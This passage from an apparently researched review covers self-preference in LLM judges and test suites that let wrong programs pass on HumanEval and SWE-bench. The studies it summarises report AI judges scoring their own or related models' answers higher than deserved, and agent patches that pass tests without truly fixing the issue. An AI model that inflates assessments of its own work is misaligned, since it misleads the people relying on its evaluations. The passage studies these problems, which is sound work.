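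The evidence is less clear on which judges to put on a panel. Pombal and colleagues compared all 2,497 possible panels of two to six of their judges and concluded that accurate members do most to reduce self-preference, but their regression doesn't support this. It predicts the members' average self-preference when judging alone, not the self-preference of the panel's vote, and it links more accurate members to more self-preference. GPT-5 may account for much of that link, since it was the most accurate judge of code and had the highest self-preference ratio.

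A panel can also hide bias when evaluators use it as the standard for judging its own members. HealthBench has no ground truth, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of judges from five model families. GPT-oss-120B was one of those judges and seemed unbiased, with a ratio of 1.00. When the researchers removed its vote, its ratio rose to about 1.3.

Disagreements between judges can help reduce self-preference. On IFEval, it fell when Pombal and colleagues dropped the criteria on which judges disagreed most. These are probably the hardest criteria, though, so dropping them could make an evaluation less demanding. Wording criteria carefully may reduce self-preference without weakening the evaluation as much, because judges on HealthBench favoured themselves more on criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, than on those that describe a merit. They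 also favoured themselves more on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges give a verdict immediately. Asking them to reason first costs only some extra text, and it might lead them to notice an error in their own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this with five Llama and Qwen judges and found a large drop in harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same five models and added their control for judging error. The table gives plain averages over the five judges, first for an immediate verdict and then for a verdict after reasoning:

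| Task | Chen, Wei and colleagues: harmful rate | Roytburg and colleagues: votes for own wrong answer | Roytburg and colleagues: excess over others' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% → 29% | 38% → 37% | 2.1 → 8.5 points |
| MMLU | 66% → 54% | 56% → 60% | 12.8 → 2.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 52% → 32% | 31% → 29% | 4.8 → 2.1 points |

The large drop in the first column barely appears in the second. The two studies counted votes differently, which may explain part of the gap. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so their harmful rate would also fall if reasoning made judges declare more ties or contradict themselves more often. Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities instead.

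The excess, which is the better measure of favouritism, fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five on code, but rose for three on mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues describe self-preference as rising on MMLU, which is true of the raw votes for four judges but not of the excess. Before-and-after comparisons are also risky because the questions can't have been the same. The MMLU results are based on 58 to 145 wrong answers per judge without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it.

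Chen, Wei and colleagues also tried models that write much longer reasoning, and these had the lowest harmful rates, at 22% on MATH500, 49% on MMLU and 11% on MBPP+. However, these were different models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), and they judged their own new answers. The improvement could come from the models as much as from the longer reasoning.

Increasing reasoning effort seems to do little to reduce self-preference in models that already reason by default. Pombal and colleagues varied GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval, and its self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide margins of error.

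### Which changes to the prompt hold up

Soumik made the broadest comparison of remedies, testing nine strategies on five judges. The results show which strategies make a judge more accurate, because Soumik measured agreement with human labels. They don't show which ones reduce self-preference, since a judge could agree with people more often and still favour its own output.

The comparison used two sets of questions. MT-Bench contains ordinary requests, and people called 97 of the 400 sampled pairs a tie. In LLMBar, one answer is always better and the other has some superficial attraction. The combined strategy asks for reasoning and marks on five criteria, and judges each pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label:

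| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | Reasoning | Both orders | Combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | Reasoning | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
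| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

Reasoning is the safest choice because it never lowered agreement on either set, though its gains were mostly small, except for Claude's. The combined strategy did best on MT-Bench, where the improvements for Claude and Gemini Flash remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, it lowered Llama's agreement by 13 points on LLMBar.

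Judging in both orders seems harmful on LLMBar mainly because of how Soumik scored it. Soumik counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because one answer is always better. On a leaderboard, a tie does less damage than a win for the wrong answer, so the LLMBar results are a weak reason to stop judging in both orders.

A remedy for one bias can strengthen another. Reasoning reduced Claude's preference for headings and bullet points from 0.68 to 0.49 on Soumik's scale. But it raised GPT-4o's preference for longer answers from −0.04, which is nearly neutral, to 0.26.

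Yang and colleagues tested a prompt aimed at self-preference. It has the judge compare the answers on one dimension of quality at a time, rather than decide which is better overall. They expected the judge to rely less on a general impression when making these narrower comparisons. The change reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, so more than two-thirds of it remained.

Scoring criteria separately helped accuracy less. When Soumik had judges score five criteria before giving a verdict, agreement on MT-Bench changed by between −1 and 2.2 points, and Llama's agreement on LLMBar fell by 8 points. Scoring criteria separately may therefore make a judge more even-handed without making it much more accurate.

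### Hiding the author and altering the judge

If judges favour text they recognise, evaluators could disguise it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers before the judge saw them. Replacing just a few words reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic difference between the two answers. This suggests that judges also respond to what an answer says, which evaluators cannot disguise without changing the answer.

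Some of the self-preference that rewording removes may not be favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the reading questions from this line of work, and only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, voted more for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points. Rewording can also make a good answer worse by introducing a clumsy synonym, and in code or mathematics it can make a correct answer wrong.

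A more direct approach is to change the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind the control study, did this with a technique called steering. The researchers compared a judge's activations when it wrongly favoured its own summary with those when it judged fairly. They built a vector (a list of numbers) from the difference and added it to the activations during later judgments.

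Steering reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, far more than changing the prompt did. However, its effect was unstable when the judge had been right to prefer its own summary, so it can also change correct verdicts. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have for GPT-5 or Claude. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) raised the more basic concern that researchers who develop a correction without controlling for judging errors may be correcting those errors instead of bias.

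### Correcting the scores afterwards

Evaluators can also leave the judge alone and adjust what its verdicts do to the ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, did this with Elo scores, which change after each comparison:

new score = old score + K × (verdict − expected verdict)

The verdict is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected verdict is calculated from the two candidates' current scores, and K scales the change in score. If two candidates have equal scores, the expected verdict is 0.5, and with the usual K of 32 the winner gains 16 points.

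Zhang and colleagues had a small neural network choose K and soften the verdict for every comparison. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. An answer that closely resembles the judge's own is a warning sign of self-preference. If the network set K to 10 and changed the verdict from 1 to 0.7, the winner would gain only 2 points. To train the network without human labels, the researchers rewarded it for bringing each judge's scores closer to the average across all judges.

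Ten models tested the method by each judging all ten, including themselves. Under ordinary Elo, the scores that judges gave themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges. After the correction, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new requests, the typical spread between judges' scores for the same model fell by 63%. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

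The first two results mostly confirm that the training worked, because the network was optimized to make judges agree. The correlation with human rankings is better evidence, although it covers only ten models. Zhang and colleagues expect the correction to make an unusually good judge slightly worse, because it pulls that judge towards the others. They also acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. One such bias could be the preference for headings and bullet points, which most of Soumik's judges showed.

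### When a judge-based ranking is defensible

The judge first has to be competent at the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend measuring how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task, and choosing different judges for different subjects. But competence isn't enough, as GPT-5's leniency towards its own failing programs shows. Whoever runs the evaluation also needs a sample of answers whose quality is known from tests or human experts, and should separately calculate the judge's error rate on failed answers from its own model family.

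Excluding a judge from comparisons that involve its own model family removes the most direct conflict of interest. When every strong judge is also a candidate, the evaluator can instead use a panel balanced by family and measure the errors its members share. Neither arrangement helps with preferences that all the judges share. For these, Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, which takes little work and doesn't depend on knowing which judge is biased.

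The gaps between ranked models must also be larger than the remaining bias. If a judge still adds 3 points to a model's win rate after correction, a 10-point lead over the next model is believable, but a 2-point lead could come entirely from the bias. An evaluator can report the close pair as tied or pay people to compare those two models, which costs far less than having people judge every pair. For programs, the evaluator should run the tests first and use the judge only for what the tests cannot measure.

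## How far self-preference changes a ranking

Most studies of self-preference measure how much a judge shifts scores, which shows only that a ranking could change, but a few show models changing places in the ranking.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family had one candidate and one judge. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of candidates on 194 everyday requests, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so the study measures preference for answers from another model in the same family.

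A judge gave a candidate one point for winning a pair in both orders and half a point if its two verdicts conflicted. Awuni and colleagues call a candidate's average score from a judge its support. Every pair shares out one point, so each judge's support averages 0.5 over the four candidates. The researchers split it into parts:

support from judge j for candidate c = 0.5 + strength of c + interaction between j and c

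A candidate's strength is how far above or below average the four judges together rate it. The interaction is how much one particular judge adds to or subtracts from that rating. Family preference is the interaction between a judge and the candidate from its own family.

The obvious way to look for it is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But strengths sum to zero, so if one candidate has strength s, the other three average −s/3, and the difference between them is 4s/3. Interactions follow the same arithmetic, which gives

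one judge, own candidate minus the others = 4/3 × (strength + interaction)

A strong candidate therefore makes its family's judge look biased, and a weak one hides its judge's bias. The alternative is to keep the candidate and change the judge. The candidate's strength is then the same on both sides and cancels out:

one candidate, own family's judge minus the other judges = 4/3 × interaction

Here are both calculations on the study's results, in percentage points, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

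| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Lift (same candidate) | Its judge's support for other families | Difference (same judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 46.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 48.6 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 50.1 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi each gave their relative the same lift of 7.6 points, but the last column makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi not biased at all. That column mostly reflects how good the candidates are, with a correlation of 0.95. The average bias over the four families is 6.7 points by either method, because the differences in candidate strength cancel out. The faulty method therefore gives the correct overall bias but assigns it to the wrong judges. Ansari and colleagues also avoided this problem by comparing judges on the same answer.

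The 6.7 points are the gap between a family's own judge and the average of the other three judges, which also favour their own families. A family's own judge adds three-quarters of that, or 5 points, compared with the average of all four judges.

The lift a judge gives a related model could still be deserved if the judge notices merits in that model's answers that other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 of the pairs. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the estimated family preference, but annotators who agree on only two-thirds of the pairs could miss small differences in quality.

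The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. It stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis the researchers tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, it fell to 3.7 points. The judges gave conflicting verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and counting those pairs as draws may hide some preference. On the remaining pairs the lift was 21.1 points, but far more of these came from Qwen than from Gemma, so the figure describes a different mix of judges.

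Familiar wording may account for much of the effect. Judges typically assigned a probability of about 1/2 to the tokens in answers from their own model family, compared with 1/4 in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family coefficient fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. Because an answer can be both predictable and good, they don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference.

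### When a lift reverses the order

Suppose judges from other families give model X 48% of the wins against model Y, so Y ranks first. If a judge from X's family replaces them and adds the average lift of 6.7 points, X's win rate rises to 54.7% and X ranks first, although neither model's answers have changed. A lift of 5 points would also put X first, at 53%.

A win rate of p corresponds to an Elo difference of

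400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Changing the judge raises X's win rate against Y from 48% to 54.7%, which moves X from 14 Elo points below Y to 33 above, a gain of 47 points.

It is more realistic to assume that the bias multiplies the odds of winning than that it adds a fixed number of percentage points. Adding 6.7 points, for example, would turn a 95% win rate into an impossible 101.7%. Using regressions, Awuni and colleagues estimated a multiplier between 1.31 and 1.35, which adds 47 to 52 Elo points whatever the starting position. A multiplier of 1.31 raises a 48% win rate by the same 6.7 points, to 54.7%, but raises 90% only to 92.2%, so the bias matters most for closely matched models.

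Awuni and colleagues compared the lift with the gaps between models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 requests. Among its top ten models in May 2026, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points, and the lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. But AlpacaEval calculates its win rates differently, and they didn't rerank its models. A judge's preference for its own family would also do little to change the order of two neighbouring models from that family, because both would gain.

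The study shows that the choice of judges changes individual results. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the candidates reached a different result than a panel with one judge per family. Each comparison is between one pair of answers to one request, and many such changes can cancel out in a ranking. Family preference also doesn't explain all of the changes, because any change of judges will change some verdicts.

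Gemma is an extreme case. Judging alone, it disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because it followed the order of the answers. If a judge favors one answer for its content and picks it with probability p each time, it will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p) when the two answers are swapped, which is at most 50%. Gemma contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs, as expected from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

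All four model families date from 2024, and the requests were open-ended and in English. Awuni and colleagues did not test closed models, such as GPT-5 or Claude, or include programming tasks.

### Shifts measured against people and a panel

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral answered 596 requests, and three trained raters marked each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then judged the answers. For each judge, the researchers fitted an equation of this form, with a further adjustment for each quality:

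judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for relatives' answers

The leniency term keeps a generous judge from looking biased, and the slope accounts for judges that respond more or less strongly than people to differences in quality. In the paper's illustration, a judge has a slope of 0.8 and an own-answer bonus of 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65.

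Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers when scoring. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models, since most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, would be about the size of the bias. The researchers warn that such effects can change rankings, but they report only shifts in scores.

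The equation assumes that people and judges like the same style, so it could count a judge's taste in formatting as a bonus for the judge's own answers. Controlling for answer length barely changed the estimates, but the researchers list style as a possible remaining influence.

Arena (2026), the company behind the Chatbot Arena website, made a newer comparison with human votes and found that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, a 70% increase would mean the model chose its own answers 68% of the time. The analysis covers individual verdicts and doesn't examine how they would change a leaderboard.

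On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with those of a panel of five judges from different families. They subtracted each judge's average deviation to remove general leniency, and expressed the remaining difference on a 100-point scale. After this correction, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the panel did. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher, the largest increase in the study, while Llama 4 Maverick scored itself only 0.2 points lower.

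The effect on a ranking depends on how the judge changes the scores of both models in a pair. GPT-5 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2.0 points, so it gained only 2.6 points on that model. It lowered the score of GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, by 1.5 points, so it gained about 6 points there. Part of GPT-5's increase may be deserved, since the two Claude judges also scored GPT-5 1.0 and 1.9 points higher than the panel did.

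Gemma 3 4B's 10.9 points probably include a lot of grading error, which tends to raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores. Gemma agreed with the panel on only 71% of criteria, the lowest of any judge, and it lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points. These scores show that the choice of judge could determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher on HealthBench, but they don't show any two models switching ranks.

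### Rankings that changed with the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the order of models directly. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, all cast in 2025 on nine models, and had five newer models judge the same pairs of answers. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the researchers could compare the order of each pair in the judges' rankings with its order in the voters' ranking. The table also shows how many percentage points more support each judge gave a developer's models than the voters did:

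| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models | Pairs in a different order from the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | 2 |

The voters put Claude Opus 4 in seventh place, and the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. Family preference may explain this rise, but some of it may also come from preferences that several judges share and the voters don't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models far more than either Claude judge did. Luna and Gemini Flash-Lite, the two judges from outside Anthropic, raised its models by an average of 6.8 points, only about 3 less than Opus did. The study can't separate these causes because it has only two outside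 judges, and they disagree sharply. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its unusual verdicts.

A large bias can also leave the ranking almost unchanged. Gemini Flash-Lite overrated Google's models by 15.5 points but changed the order of only two pairs. The voters had already ranked Google's and OpenAI's models in the top four and Anthropic's in the bottom three, so the judge's preferences mostly widened existing gaps.

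Collecting more verdicts would not remove such a bias. Larger samples reduce random variation, but they only make a biased judge more consistent in its own ranking. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 comparisons for the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear favourite. The Opus judge failed to settle on the voters' favourite for eight of those pairs, and Luna failed for 16.

Two other comparisons found ranking reversals that favoured the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), changing the judge reversed the order of about a fifth to a quarter of the model pairs on Arena-Hard, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges disagreed about which model was best on MT-Bench, with three different models ranked first. The Qwen judge ranked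 its own answers joint first, although the judges' combined scores put them last.

The order did change in both comparisons, and self-preference is a likely explanation. But neither comparison had a ground truth to check the judge against, so the judge may have been right.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge may also favour a model from another family that was trained on the judge's answers. To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained separate copies of an untuned Mistral 7B on the same 30,000 requests, each with answers from a different teacher model (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3-70B). They did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The three teachers then judged contests between the copies.

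On AlpacaEval 2.0, the order of two Mistral copies depended on the judge:

| Judge | Wins for the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Wins for the copy trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each teacher ranked its own student first. The student's win rate changed by 18.3 points when the judge changed, nearly three times the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found. The result doesn't show which student was better or how much each judge contributed to the difference.

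Li, Sun and colleagues calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% under GPT-4o, which is 19.9% higher than its average of 45.95%. For Gemini's student the figure is 16.9%, and the mean of the two gives a leakage score of 18.4%. Over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard together, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when models closely related to the teachers judged, and to 2.8% with older models from the same families.

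The effect was small or absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with scores of −0.1% for the Mistral copies and 1.7% for the Qwen copies. The effect also depends on the training method. When the teachers only chose between pairs of ready-made answers for the student to learn from, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 5.2%.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students seem to have picked up styles and formats that their teachers favour.

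Evidence from public leaderboards is more limited. Three Vicuna models, which the researchers describe as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher. This comparison covers only four models, and the two leaderboards differ in much more than the judge.

Preference leakage makes it harder to find an independent judge. An evaluator can exclude models from the judge's own family, but developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show which other models were trained on the judge's outputs.

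### Models that make the judge's mistakes

Two models can also resemble each other in the questions they get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether this affects a judge's marks. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

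Two models that are each 90% accurate would, by chance, both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects, without showing the judges the solutions. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure accuracy and similarity. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35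 and 0.65, and all nine remained statistically significant.

In one example, the judge ranked the weaker model first. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1-70B got 51%. The two formats are not identical, but a ten-point gap in the opposite direction is hard to explain by format alone.

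This reversal can happen without the judge favoring its relative's style, because models that share the judge's misconceptions more often give wrong answers that it marks as correct. Replacing the judge with a model from another family helps only if the new judge makes different mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

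## Whether tests let wrong programs pass

A test suite runs a program on only a few of an enormous number of possible inputs. If the tests are correct, one failure shows that the program is wrong, but passing them all shows only that it works on the inputs tested. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete program that passes every test, and a leaderboard counts it as a success.

### A bug that three tests miss

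The function below should return the largest number in a list. It goes through the list and remembers the best number so far, starting from 0:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

| Test | List | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | −2, 4, −9 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −5, −2, −9 | −2 | 0 |

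The function passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. It gives the wrong answer when every number is negative, because none of them exceeds the starting value of 0.

Line coverage, the most common measure of test coverage, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Here the first test alone reaches 100%. It also makes the comparison both true and false, since 3 and 8 each exceed the best number so far and 5 doesn't. Every test runs the faulty line, but only the fourth list produces a wrong output.

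Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. If a bug affects a share f of the inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. Suppose the bug appears only when every number in a list is negative, and each list has ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. Then f is 1/1,024, and 100 random lists would all miss the bug 91% of the time, while someone who thought to test a list of only negative numbers would catch it with one test.

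Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests catch bugs. A tool plants small bugs in a correct program, and the mutation score is the share of them that the tests catch. A correct version of this function starts with `best = numbers[0]`. Suppose the tool makes three faulty copies: one reverses the comparison, one returns the last number, and one starts from 0. The first three tests catch only the first two copies, so their mutation score is 67% even though they run every line.

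Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *TESTGENEVAL*, evaluated tests that language models wrote for large Python projects. GPT-4o's tests did best, running 35.2% of the lines and catching 18.8% of the planted bugs. If the bugs were spread evenly over the code, its tests caught about half of those in the lines they ran.

### Eighty times as many tests

The result that made false passes a prominent concern came from EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. Jiawei Liu and colleagues presented it in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* and used it to extend HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as before. The tool works in four steps:

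1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and proposes about 30 difficult new ones.
2. A program alters these inputs to produce about 1,000 more. It might add 1 to a number, repeat an item in a list or delete part of a string.
3. Hand-written conditions, such as n > 0, remove inputs that the task doesn't allow.
4. The reference solution runs on each remaining input, and its output becomes the expected one.

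ChatGPT therefore supplies inputs but not the correct outputs, so the tests depend on the reference solutions being right. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made it refuse the 31st of any month. None of the original tests had exposed this fault. The researchers rewrote and tested all the solutions before using them.

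For example, the new tests caught a wrong program that ChatGPT wrote when asked for the sorted common items of two lists. The program sorted the items and then put them into a Python set, which doesn't keep their order. The original test inputs happened to give sorted results anyway, but using [6, 8, 1] for both lists did not.

Scores fell for almost every model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with one answer per problem and no random choice of words, then as pass@1 over many sampled answers:

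| Model | One answer: original tests → extended tests | Sampled answers: original tests → extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 → 76.2 | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 → 63.4 | 69.4 → 62.5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 → 64.6 | 61.6 → 54.5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 → 67.1 | 71.6 → 67.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 → 42.7 | 52.0 → 43.1 |

Across the 26 models in the study, pass rates fell by as much as 23% in relative terms with one answer per problem, and 29% for pass@100. With one answer per problem, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder and beat Phind on the original tests, but both scored higher than ChatGPT on the extended tests. Two smaller models, SantaCoder and Vicuna-7B, also overtook versions of InCoder.

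EvalPlus showed clearly that HumanEval overstated how much these models could do, but gave weaker evidence that HumanEval had ranked them wrongly. WizardCoder's new lead over ChatGPT is two problems out of 164, and the leads of SantaCoder and Vicuna are one problem each. On sampled answers, Phind, ChatGPT and WizardCoder stayed in that order under both sets of tests.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller suite that would do the same work, which shows how little coverage guarantees. They added a few of the new tests to the original ones, choosing them by different rules. The extended tests had revealed 20 false passes among GPT-4's answers. The last column, worked out from the scores, shows how many of these each smaller suite caught:

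| Rule for choosing the added tests | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score | False passes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every branch of the code that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 of 20 |
| Catch every planted bug that the full suite catches | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 of 20 |
| Catch every wrong program by the other models | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 of 20 |

The first two suites are almost the same size, but tests chosen to catch planted bugs revealed more than twice as many false passes as tests chosen for coverage. Choosing tests that caught other models' wrong answers worked best, probably because language models tend to fail on the same inputs.

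A later benchmark also showed that tests can run nearly every line of code and still let wrong programs pass. For *CodeBenchGen* (2024), GPT-4 turned code from public projects into 1,931 tasks and wrote tests that ran 94.2% of the lines in the reference solutions. Adding tests written by GPT-3.5 raised coverage by only 1.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-4's score from 42.5% to 37.2%.

### Repairs that pass without fixing the problem

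SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, uses tests written by the projects' own developers. They wrote the tests to check a particular fix and didn't need them to reject every wrong fix that someone else might try.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI had people check. The patches came from three coding agents, which are models with software for reading files, editing code and running commands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

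Next they built a tool called PatchDiff to find patches that behave differently from the human repair. A language model reads both versions and writes a test that one should pass and the other fail. The tool runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy, the algebra library. Creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed ordinary points, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject.

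A patch can differ from the human repair and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the bug reports didn't specify what should happen in the disputed cases. Counting only the certain errors, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these had raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

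*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found fewer false passes but looked at many more agents. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on the human repair and the agents' patches, and reviewed every disagreement by hand. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, although 93 developers had already vetted the benchmark for OpenAI. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong.

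In one task, a plotting library had to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, any point that lacked one coordinate also lacked the other. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each coordinate separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. It passed the original test but failed when only one coordinate had missing values.

SWE-bench also passed some wrong programs because of an error in how it read test results from a log. Its software misread entries that ran over two lines, so it didn't check some tests properly. Correcting this exposed 79 more wrong passes in SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did.

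*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and highest count. Its expanded test suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. To build the suites, GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code that each human fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to reject them.

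Targeting unexecuted lines added little here too. GPT-5's first batch of tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Adding tests for unexecuted lines increased the average drop to 11.3 points, and adding the attacks increased it to 14.6. On a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the average drop was 16.5 points, so even a harder benchmark's tests may let many wrong programs pass.

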